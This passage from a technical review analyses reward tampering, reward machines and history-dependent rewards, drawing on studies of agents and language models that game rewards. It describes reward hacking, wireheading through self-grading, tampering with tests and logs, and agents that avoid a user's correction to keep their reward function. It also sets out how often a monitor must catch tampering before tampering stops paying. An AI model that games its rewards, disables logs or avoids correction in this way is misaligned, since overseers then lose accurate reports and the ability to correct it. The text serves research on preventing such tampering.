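Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents on the published reward, and both went back and forth instead of finishing the race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used well-behaved agents for another purpose and had to train them on the hidden score, because agents trained only on the visible reward learn the exploit on their own.

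The 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao tested language models with episodes of 50 steps. Perfect laps and perfect back-and-forth would then both earn 25 visible points, with hidden scores of 50 and 0. They ran each model for 100 episodes without training it on the task and without telling it the goal:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
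| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

These are average scores, and the study doesn't give the share of episodes in which each model used the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, sailed nearly perfect laps. GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, but judging by its average, it seems to have mixed some progress with some looping and many wasted moves. Çağatan and Zhao describe the result for Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a clear exploit, but the model's visible reward was so low that aimless wandering seems a better description.

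The evidence from training is much clearer. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four had visible and hidden scores well below zero. After training, all four went back and forth on one arrow tile. The two largest scored about 22 visible points, close to the maximum of 25, but their hidden scores were near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' failure to explore, but exploring more would not have been enough. Laps earn no more visible reward than the loop, so a model that discovered them would have had no reason to switch. (The study puts the maximum visible reward at about 50, which is right for episodes of 100 steps.)

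They also gave the model a longer memory in another gridworld, where crossing a forbidden tile reduces the visible reward only if a supervisor is present. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two made no difference, and it still learned to take the forbidden shortcut. The theory would predict this, because the model received more history but its reward stayed the same.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash sailed clockwise by default, for a visible reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. The models then wrote themselves new instructions after seeing only their visible rewards. After three rounds, the median hidden score had fallen to −10 for Claude and 12 for Gemini. The visible reward had also fallen, to −5 for Claude and 4 for Gemini, so the new instructions had mostly led the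 models to a worse strategy, although Gallego calls this reward hacking. There were only three runs per model, and the results varied widely.

Neither Gallego nor Çağatan and Zhao tried a reward with memory, so the machine's 44 against −100 comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* does test logic-based rewards, but in three other gridworlds from the same collection. It measures how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training.

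| Gridworld | Hand-written reward | True-or-false logic | Logic with degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The logic-based rewards did much worse in two of the three. Part of the reason may be that the paper's formulas with degrees used only what the agent could observe, while hand-written rewards sometimes use other information. Whatever the reason, a formula can state the rule correctly and still produce a reward that is hard to learn from.

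### What a finite machine cannot track

A reward machine can't enforce the rule of one correction per error without a cap on errors, because it has a finite number of states. Suppose the machine has 10 states, and consider 11 runs, one for each number of errors from 0 to 10. At least two of these runs, say those with 3 and 7 errors, must leave the machine in the same state. If the agent then issues three corrections, the machine gives the same reward for them in both runs, although only the run with 3 errors satisfies the rule. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

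A reward machine can in principle count events if the designer can set a limit on the count. If an agent can make at most 100 errors in an episode, the machine needs about 100 states to count them. But the agent has to learn what to do in each extra state, and tracking several counts at once multiplies the number of states.

LTLf is weaker still, because it covers only part of what finite automata can express, as Umili and colleagues point out. For example, no LTLf formula can check whether the robot has opened a door an even number of times, which a two-state machine can do. A related language, LDLf, covers everything finite automata can express.

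### Rules about runs that never end

Some systems have no natural last step, and designers may want rules such as "never freeze the camera" to hold forever. Such a rule is hard to translate faithfully into a reward, because nobody can observe a complete infinite run and the usual ways of adding up infinitely many rewards all introduce some distortion.

Discounting can lead an agent to choose a route that is less likely to satisfy the rule "eventually deliver the parcel". Suppose one route delivers the parcel for certain at step 100, while another delivers it at step one with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. With a reward of 1 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 0.37 for the certain route and 0.5 for the risky one, so the agent takes the risky one. A discount factor of 0.999 fixes this case, but the same problem returns if the certain route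 takes 1,000 steps. No discount factor below 1 is right for every environment, and the designer may not know the environment in advance.

"Always" is harder, because tiny risks add up. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing the camera at each step is certain to break the rule eventually over an infinite run. But with a penalty of 1 for the first freeze and a discount factor of 0.99, it loses only about 0.01 on average compared with a policy that never freezes the camera. A learner that tried each policy for 1,000 steps would usually see no difference.

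Using the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the rule is "keep delivering forever" and the robot delivers at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It satisfies the rule, but its average reward tends to zero, as it does for a robot that delivers once and stops.

Finite episodes avoid these difficulties but can change what a rule means. Over an infinite run, a robot that keeps freezing the camera violates the rule "eventually the camera works and keeps working". In a finite episode, the rule is satisfied if the camera is working at the last step, so a robot could keep the camera frozen until then, switch it back on, and still satisfy the rule.

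### Machines written from language, images and raw states

The hand-made parts are the main practical obstacle to using reward machines, and several recent systems try to remove them. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of the task in ordinary language. A large language model chooses the events and writes the machine. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, serves as the labelling function and decides which events are true in each picture. The paper contrasts this approach with two earlier systems. ARM-FM also uses a model to write the machine, but builds the labelling function from the environment's source code. Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns its labelling function from recorded runs that people have labelled.

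Vision-language models make mistakes, and a single false "delivered" could put an ordinary reward machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. RM-VLM therefore keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a delivery, and the labeller catches 90% of deliveries but also wrongly reports one in 10% of the other steps. At each step, the chance of a true report is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A report is equally likely to be true or false, so after one RM-VLM puts the probability of "delivered" at one half. The reward is the change in the expected total, so if a delivery is worth 1, the agent gets 0.5 for now.

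The language model also supplies information about which events must happen before others. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task while the reward machine still records the drawer as locked. RM-VLM completed tasks more often than earlier methods that get rewards from vision-language models, across grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world. However, its error rates come from comparing the labels with correct ones on recorded runs. An agent that learns to seek out the labeller's mistakes could encounter errors much more often than those rates suggest.

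Umili and colleagues start with a known rule but don't specify what its symbols mean. They build the automaton into a neural network in a form that ordinary training can adjust. The network then learns from examples and the rule itself which images count as which events.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, do without a labelling function. Their machine takes a transition when a condition on the raw state is true, such as "x is at least 9 and y is below 2". One of their algorithms needs the designer to supply this machine. The other starts with a one-state machine as its guess and compares the rewards it predicts with those the agent receives. Whenever they differ, the algorithm adds the episode to a list of counterexamples and finds a new machine that fits them all. Both algorithms matched existing reward-machine methods and beat ordinary reinforcement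 learning in the paper's tests.

The second algorithm helps an agent work out a reward that already exists, so somebody still has to decide what to reward. Conditions on the raw state remove the need for a hand-written detector, but they still depend on sensor readings.

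## Can a history-dependent reward remove the incentive to tamper?

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues worked out when an agent gains by corrupting the sensor readings that determine its reward. They show that a history-dependent reward can remove the incentive for this input tampering, although nobody would want to use the particular reward in their argument. Such a reward can't in general stop an agent from replacing the reward function itself, so they address that by changing how the agent plans.

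### What a diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse agents. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for everything else, such as the floor or the camera. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means that the agent knows X when it makes that decision.

An agent has a control incentive on a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through the variable, to its reward. The cleaning robot's diagram has one such chain through the floor and another through the camera, but none through the clock on the wall. The robot therefore gains nothing by changing the clock, however capable it becomes.

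If every causal chain from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing that variable only by making it more informative. For example, if the robot uses its map of the dirt only for planning, it may gain by making the map more accurate, but not by marking dirty spots as clean.

An arrow proves much less than a missing arrow does, because it only means that one thing *may* affect another. The same diagram fits a reward of 1 for each clean image and a reward that is always 0.5, whatever the image shows. To show that the robot gains by freezing the camera, a designer has to compute the returns, which are 9 if it freezes the camera and 7 if it doesn't. A missing arrow is also an assumption about the world. If the designer forgot that the reward program takes the time from the wall clock, the diagram will wrongly show no incentive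 to tamper with the clock.

### Fake diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area. In one version, the agent and the reward function both receive information about only four tiles near the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area.

Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. (A fifth fake clears the lens.) The world contains only one real diamond, so the agent does best by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. The reward function can't detect this because it receives only the latest view, not the steps the agent took to produce it.

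Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering is optimal under certain conditions when rewards depend only on the latest observation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action is always available and always yields 1, and honest actions yield at most r < 1 on average. With discount factor γ, tampering at every step yields a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can achieve. An honest action yields at most r now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so it falls short by at least 1 − r. This holds for every γ below 1, including 0 (myopic training).

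They also trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using each model's grade of its own answer as the reward. When Llama summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, quality reached about 0.20. On summaries, models overrated themselves by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when training ignored the grade, so some of the inflation did not come from rewarding the grade.

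A reward that depends on the whole record can break one of the conditions in this proof, because tampering need no longer yield 1.

### A reward for following one policy

Everitt and colleagues' Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy π reliably does the task, a history-dependent reward exists that avoids the input-tampering problem. The policy picks a fixed action for every possible history, and the reward function has the full history of observations and actions, so the reward function can check at each step whether the agent has followed π. The reward is 1 as long as every action so far matches π, and 0 from the first mismatch onwards.

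An agent that follows π for T steps earns a total reward of T, while one that departs from it at step k earns only k − 1. Adding fake diamonds is a departure, so the agent loses all later rewards if it does so. In the diamond world, the paper's version of this reward requires the agent to step up, step right and then stop.

The record has to include actions, since a well-timed freeze can produce the same images as honest cleaning.

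The paper calls this solution "perhaps impractical". To write the reward, the designer must already know a policy π that does the job, and could usually install π directly. The agent also has no reason to look for a better method, since any improvement counts as a mismatch with π. If the world is random or unknown, π may not even exist, because the observations may not carry enough information about the task for any policy to succeed reliably.

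A usable reward has to depend on whether the task is done, not how, so that the agent is free to find an efficient method. But then the measure of success has to be based on observations that the agent can influence, which was the original problem.

The camera robot's rule about freeze commands is a compromise. It lets the robot clean in any way and withholds reward only for a listed form of tampering, so the designer has to think of every form in advance. The rule would miss a robot that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, because that robot issues only ordinary movement commands. Everitt and colleagues point out that the camera in such a case still shows whatever is in front of it, so a check that the camera works properly would find nothing wrong.

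### How often does the designer have to catch the robot?

So far the log has detected every freeze. Suppose instead that it detects a freeze with probability p, and that the robot loses all its reward for the episode when it does. Freezing at step one now yields 9(1 − p) on average, compared with 7 for cleaning. Freezing gives the higher average reward whenever p is below 2/9, or about 22%.

In an episode of T steps, cleaning yields T − 3 and freezing yields (T − 1)(1 − p), so the threshold for p is 2/(T − 1). A longer episode lowers this threshold, which helps the designer, because freezing saves the robot only two steps in total. If the floor instead gets dirty again every ten steps, and an honest robot earns 7 in every ten, the saving recurs and the threshold rises towards 30% as the episode gets longer.

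| Episode length | Threshold if the floor stays clean | Threshold if it gets dirty every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 22% | 22% |
| 100 steps | 2.0% | 29% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.2% | 30% |

To remove the incentive to tamper, the designer generally has to catch at least a fraction 1 − H/F of attempts, where H is the return from honest work and F is the return from unnoticed tampering. If a task is so hard that honest work earns almost nothing, the designer has to catch nearly every attempt.

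It also matters that the robot forfeits all its reward, including what it earned before it was caught. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of noticing the frozen camera at each step from step two, and the robot loses only its rewards from then on. Freezing the camera yields about 7.03, slightly more than cleaning, even though the check catches the robot in 37% of episodes. If the robot also loses its earlier rewards, freezing yields only 5.67, less than cleaning. The simplest way to make the robot forfeit everything is to give all the reward at the end of the episode.

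False alarms reduce the expected reward for cleaning to 7(1 − q), where q is the probability that the check wrongly flags an honest robot. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could spot reward hacking from a description of the task, the agent's trajectory and the outcome. By majority vote over three tries, the model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A check with those rates would have a p of 35%, above the 22% that would be enough without false alarms. But freezing would yield 5.85 and cleaning only 2.63, because honest robots would be flagged more often than cheating ones. The model got no records from the host computer or of how the reward was produced, so a detector with those records might do much better.

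Designers of coding agents face a similar choice, because the usual tests check only the final state of the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds a training monitor that searches the full log of commands, file accesses and network activity for listed warning signs. Its data also suggest that securing the test environment matters. In a hardened environment, runs that tampered with the testing software passed 41% of the time, against 60% overall. The lower pass rate doesn't prove that tampering had stopped helping, since agents may tamper mostly on problems they can't solve.

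### Replacing the reward function

Now suppose the robot can edit the program that computes its reward. At step one it installs a program that gives 1 at every later step, and then it idles. The command log contains the edit, but the rule that would have withheld reward for it is gone. As Everitt and colleagues put it, the original function cannot "punish" the agent once a new one is in place. An immediate penalty for the edit may not help either, because the new program can give enough reward to outweigh any penalty.

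Their remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, is current-reward-function optimisation. Let Θₜ be the reward function in place at step t. A standard agent choosing an action at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps, so it scores each future state with the function that will be in place then. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring all the states it predicts for each plan with the function in place now. The plan "edit the program, then idle" leads to images of a dirty floor, for which the current function gives no reward.

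This does not stop the robot from freezing the camera, since the present function would give 1 for every frozen image. The robot needs both changes. In the table, "history" means the rule that gives no reward after a freeze command.

| How the robot plans | What the reward depends on | Clean | Freeze camera | Edit reward program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Latest image | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Standard | History | 7 | 0 | 9 |
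| Current function | Latest image | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Current function | History | 7 | 0 | 0 |

However, the agent's later self will follow whatever reward function is in place by then. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its present function, even if the user tries to correct it. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though it would go on following its present function, so it has no reason to protect or change it.

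TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents behave differently in a version of the diamond world where the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. The agent can also change the function by stepping on special tiles. An optimal standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds worth 1 and collects everything. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent walks past the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, but it has no incentive to seek the correction, so the good result depends on the user standing on its route.

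The proof for TI-ignoring agents needs two assumptions. One is that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if a trading partner inspects the robot's reward function before agreeing to a deal, since the robot may then gain by installing one that looks more cooperative.

The function must also be "state-based", which here means that the reward for step t must not depend on which reward function is in place at step t. Rewards with memory can still meet this condition. A designer could easily break it by accident, for example by adding the rule "no reward after anyone edits the reward program". The robot would then lose reward if the user corrected the program, so it would gain by preventing the correction. Everitt and colleagues don't discuss this rule, but it gives the robot the kind of stake in future reward functions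 that the assumption excludes.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter used a diamond world in which the agent can change what earns reward by pushing around the words that describe it. The standard agent learned to make rocks count and collected more reward. The modified agent left the words alone and did better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate values for rocks and diamonds and followed whichever the current description named, so the designers had to tell it how to read the description. That is harder when the reward function is a large program or a neural network.

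*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that needs less built-in knowledge. The agent learns a model of its reward. When it receives a reward that the model didn't predict, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

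They tested this in a diamond world where a switch changes the value of rocks from −1 to 10. Over ten runs, the ordinary agent learned to exploit the switch, while the modified agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The modified agent first needed practice in a version without the switch. In another of their worlds, skipping such practice left the method no better than ordinary training. A simpler method, which freezes the reward model after the initial practice and makes no further checks, matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks. But it failed badly in a world where early practice produced a wrong reward model.

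### Rewarding what the agent believes

An agent that tampers with its own camera may still know what the world is really like. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes to use this knowledge. It responds to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If the agent estimates that the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average reward without the box. The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 77% for an average reward of 0.7. Exploring can bring P arbitrarily close to 1.

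A belief-based reward function takes the agent's belief about the world as input instead of its observations. A robot that has just frozen its camera over a dirty floor still believes the floor is dirty, so it gets no reward. Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-ignoring agent with such a reward has no incentive to corrupt its own model of the world, provided the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

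The belief is difficult to read. One model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads both in the same way would reward the opposite behaviour in the later model. Even with a stable model, the agent may find beliefs that the reward function misreads.

The belief also has to keep track of the right things. Agents often learn their model by predicting future observations. In the diamond world, the agent can clear its lens and see the real tiles again, so remembering where the diamonds are improves its predictions. If the cleaning robot can never unfreeze its camera, the dirt on the floor will never affect another image, and training does not favor a model that remembers it.

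Opryshko and colleagues had a related problem in the tomato world, where their method worked only when they supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes and was unaffected by the bucket's illusion.

A belief summarises the history, so it can't contain anything that the history lacks. A history-dependent reward can therefore capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The practical advantage of a belief-based reward is that the agent has already summarised the history, and the summary contains everything the agent uses to plan.

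### What experiments have found

No experiment appears to have compared state-based and history-dependent rewards, with everything else equal, in a world where the agent could tamper with either. Two recent studies come fairly close.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a 5×5 grid with four dirty tiles. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the tiles that don't look dirty, while the true score counts deliveries to the bin. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's score, with some guidance towards the dirt and the bin, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, but it had hidden dirt under the rug twice and delivered none to the bin.

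Osei then added a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and a penalty of 2 for ending the episode with undelivered dirt on board. The penalty for hiding dirt was now larger than the 1 point the robot gained on the sensor by hiding it. The new robot also scored 23, but it delivered two units of dirt and never used the rug. Osei says its final policy also abandoned no dirt, which can't be quite right. Osei counts one penalty in the final run, and since the robot covered no dirt, it must have ended the run still carrying some.

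The result can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the second robot trained for 800 episodes and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both robots worked on a single fixed layout. The penalty also requires no memory of earlier steps, because covering dirt is an action and the state includes whether the robot is carrying any. So the study is better evidence for penalising a known trick as it happens than for history-dependent rewards.

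*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compares a reward with memory against one without. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Without memory, it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. With memory, it also gets an extra reward based on three "needs" that grow over time. Seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door relieves a need, and the extra reward is the amount of relief. In some runs, the agent can also reset all its needs with a single action, which is a form of input tampering.

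| Reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Goal only | 11 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The reward with memory performed best when the agent couldn't tamper with it, but far worse than no extra reward when the agent could. But the goal-only agent had nothing to reset, so this comparison still doesn't test the two rewards under the same threat.

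The incentives alone don't explain the failures. The needs reward can never add up to more than 0.75, and Metoyer calculated that the best plan was to reset once or twice and then finish the task. That plan would have earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts, but the agents typically earned about 0.7. They hadn't really learned to tamper either. With a free reset, they acted almost at random and chose the reset in 6% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that frequent small rewards from resetting made it hard for the agents to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

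The effect of the penalty only roughly fits the threshold argument. In a simplified version of the task, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. The agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. But at 0.01, where the best plan still resets, but only once, and then reaches the goal, most runs never learned the task. For the camera robot, this means that catching slightly more than 2/9 of freezes would make cleaning the better plan, but might not be enough for the robot to learn to clean.

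## Can the record of the past itself be tampered with?

The rule about freeze commands works only while the command log is complete. Suppose the cleaning robot can switch off logging in one step. If it does this at step one and freezes the camera at step two, the image shows a clean floor from step three onwards. The log contains no freeze command, so the robot earns 8, compared with 7 for cleaning. Under the original reward, which depended only on the image, the robot gained nothing by tampering with the log. The new rule gives it a control incentive over the log, because the log now affects the reward.

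The designer can make the log harder to reach. If switching it off takes k steps, tampering earns 9 − k, so it no longer beats honest work once k reaches 2. But the robot only has to tamper once per episode. In a 100-step episode where the floor gets dirty again every ten steps, honest work earns 70 and tampering earns 99 − k, so the robot gains by tampering unless switching off the log takes at least 29 steps.

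### How a single error spreads

A history-dependent reward needs a detector (the labelling function), a memory, and often a log. The machine for "eventually deliver, never freeze" gives a reward of 1 for each step in u₁, the state after a delivery. A state-based alternative gives a reward of 1 for each step at which a sensor finds a parcel on the desk. The trace below compares the two when the sensor makes a single mistake, at step two.

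| Step | What happens | Sensor reading | Machine state | Machine's reward | State-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot carries the parcel | No parcel on desk | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The robot puts the parcel on the desk | No parcel, no delivery (wrong) | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The parcel lies on the desk | Parcel on desk, no new delivery | u₀ | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | The parcel lies on the desk | Parcel on desk, no new delivery | u₀ | 0 | 1 |
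| 5 | The parcel lies on the desk | Parcel on desk, no new delivery | u₀ | 0 | 1 |

The state-based reward recovers at step three because the parcel is still there. The machine changes state only when a delivery occurs, and the only delivery has already happened. In a 100-step episode, the robot would lose 1 point from the missed reading under the state-based reward and all 99 under the machine. The machine would recover if the robot could deliver again, or if the machine's transition depended on a lasting condition such as "parcel on desk".

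False alarms can do as much damage. No transition leads out of u₂, the state after a freeze, so one false report of a freeze ends the robot's rewards for the episode. If the detector makes this mistake on 1% of steps, an honest robot has a 63% chance of ending up in u₂ within 100 steps. Under a state-based reward that withheld 1 point per false alarm, the same errors would reduce its return by about 1%.

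Errors in the memory spread in the same way, even if the detector is perfect. If a fault or an edit changes the stored state from u₀ to u₁, the robot receives a reward of 1 per step without delivering anything, and no later event returns the machine to u₀. The machine discards events once it has processed them, so nobody can check its state against them afterwards.

A log keeps the events, so a designer who finds a wrong entry can correct it and recompute the rewards. But a single entry may have a large effect on the return. If the deletion takes no extra time, deleting the line that records the freeze at step one raises the cleaning robot's return from 0 to 9.

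### Interference from outside

In his master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) measured how agents cope when someone interferes with their event labels. He used three small worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and relies on a reward machine for memory. In Cookie World, the agent has to press a button that makes a cookie appear. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction in one room and collects the matching symbol in another. Keys World was the hardest to learn.

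Nodari trained the agents normally and interfered only afterwards, during 1,000 episodes per agent. Without interference, the agents he tested never failed. The table shows the share of episodes that failed under random interference. It covers ten agents per world, all trained with extra rewards for progress.

| World | 50% of labels hit by random loss of events | 50% of labels hit by random false events |
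|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 11.9% | 50.5% |
| Keys World | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Symbol World | 0.01% | 7.2% |

False events did more harm than missing ones. In Symbol World, every failure under false events came from collecting a wrong symbol, never from running out of time. Nodari suggests that a false instruction at the right moment put the machine in the wrong state, and the agent then efficiently carried out the wrong task.

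He also tried hiding particular events instead of random ones. In Keys World, hiding a chosen transition when it first occurred affected 0.8% of labels and made the same ten agents fail 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when 1% of labels were lost at random. An agent trained without the extra rewards failed in 66% of episodes when less than 0.3% of labels were changed. This result comes from a single agent, because the other nine trained that way had not learned the task properly. In Cookie World, hiding the button press once had no effect on success, since the agents could press the button again.

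In all of these tests, an outside attacker interfered to make the agents fail. The thesis therefore shows a weak point in reward machines but doesn't test whether an agent would exploit it. An agent that tampered for its own benefit would want the opposite kind of error, a label that records a success it hasn't achieved. No published experiment appears to give an agent control over its own event labels and reward it for the result. Metoyer's agents, which could reset the needs that their reward depended on, come closest.

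### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

Nodari later co-authored two papers on random errors in labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for learning the reward machine itself from such labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to worlds with continuous movement. The designer supplies a list of possible events, and the agent must work out which sequence of them earns the reward.

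The method starts by estimating how much to trust each report. If 2 of the 108 squares in an office have coffee and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time, because most squares have none.

After each episode, the method uses these probabilities to draw ten possible versions of what happened. A logic-based learning program looks for a small machine that fits most of them. Each mismatch and each added rule adds a penalty, so the program can ignore a rare sequence instead of building a sensor error into the machine. Meanwhile, the agent trains with a probability for each machine state. If the machine's predicted endings differ too much from the real ones, the program learns a new machine.

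The 2026 paper tested sensor confidence levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0.8 means a 20% error rate. In the main tests, usually only the sensor for the first event was unreliable. Across six tasks, agents with a learned machine did about as well as agents given the correct one, except on the hardest office task at 0.8 confidence. An older method that treated every label as correct generally did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

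Agents still struggled with long tasks. At a sensor reliability of 0.8, they could learn to visit three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each event has an 80% chance of being read correctly, a record of three events has no errors 51% of the time, and a record of five only 33%. The 2024 version also tested a level of 0.5, at which half the reports of an event are false. When all the relevant sensors were that unreliable, training didn't finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.75.

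### Errors that an agent profits from

These methods rely on assumptions that tampering would break. Parac and colleagues assume that the sensors' errors are independent of one another and that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure. They suggest that a person who can judge the task accurately could supply that information. Because it is reliable, the program can use it to tell a good machine from a bad one. If the agent could also fool the person, the program would learn a machine that rewards whatever fooled them.

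Random errors also occur at a rate that doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Suppose a building has 100 corners and the detector wrongly reports a delivery in exactly one of them. A robot that wanders around gets a false report in 1% of the corners it visits, so a designer who tests the detector this way will find it 99% accurate. But a robot trained on the detector's reports may discover the corner where the detector is always wrong and go there in every episode, because training reinforces behavior that earns reward, even when the report is false.

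Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the detector makes the same mistake every time. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot puts a 60% probability on gold in one square that actually holds pyrite. A simple way to track the reward machine's state treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding gold, so the estimated probability that the robot has gold rises from 60% after one dig to 84% after two and 99% after five.

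In their setup, the robot trains on the true reward, so it gains nothing by distorting its own estimates. But some systems, including RM-VLM and the method of Parac and colleagues, compute the reward from the tracked probabilities. If such a system treated repeated digs as independent, a robot could earn nearly full reward by digging five times in one square of worthless rock and then going to the depot. Li and colleagues propose training a model to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history, so that it can learn that five digs in one square are no better than one.

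Parac and colleagues found a mild version of this accumulation. When all the relevant sensors were unreliable, agents using the correct, handmade machine did worse than agents using a learned one. At every step, the correct machine added a small probability that the task was already complete, and over a long episode these additions could end the run too early.

### Judging an agent from its transcript

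An AI agent that works on a computer usually leaves a transcript of its messages, its commands and the responses it received. In *BenchShield*, published in September 2026, a language model judging from such transcripts missed 65% of the hacks, flagged 62.5% of the honest runs and was right in only 36.4% of tries. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 40 hacks and 40 honest runs, on which coin flips would be right about half the time.

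*BenchShield* concludes that a transcript alone contains too little information. This can't fully explain the 36% score, because a judge with no information would score about 50%. Part of the gap may come from definitions. For example, benchmarks differ on whether an exploit counts if the agent tried it and then gave up.

Still, the transcripts didn't show which of the agent's changes the host computer accepted, what files the scoring program received, or which program's output became the reward. In one run, an agent tried to edit some stored build files and then abandoned the attempt. The transcript shows the edit, but confirming that it never affected the score requires a record of what the scoring program received.

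A record of the agent's actions can also end before the tampering happens. In another run, the agent had to write a program that plans movements for a simulated two-legged robot. Its program also reduced the robot's mass to almost nothing, which makes nearly any movement pass the test. The agent edited only its own files, and the robot's mass changed later, when the scoring program ran the submission.

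*BenchShield* therefore collects records from the host computer, covering file and network access, what the scoring program received and where the reward came from. Language models then review the parts that need interpretation. In a test of 144 runs, this system reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 (96%). The transcript judge had to answer every time, so the two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. But even if the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors, the system was right 84% of the time.

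This difference is large enough to reverse the incentive. With the transcript judge's error rates, the cleaning robot would earn more by freezing the camera than by cleaning. On tasks that agents could exploit, the system with host records cleared 37 of 50 honest runs and missed 2 of 60 exploits. It reached no verdict on another 10 honest runs and 8 exploits. At those rates, if runs without a verdict earn no reward, cleaning would earn about 5.2 and freezing the camera about 0.3.

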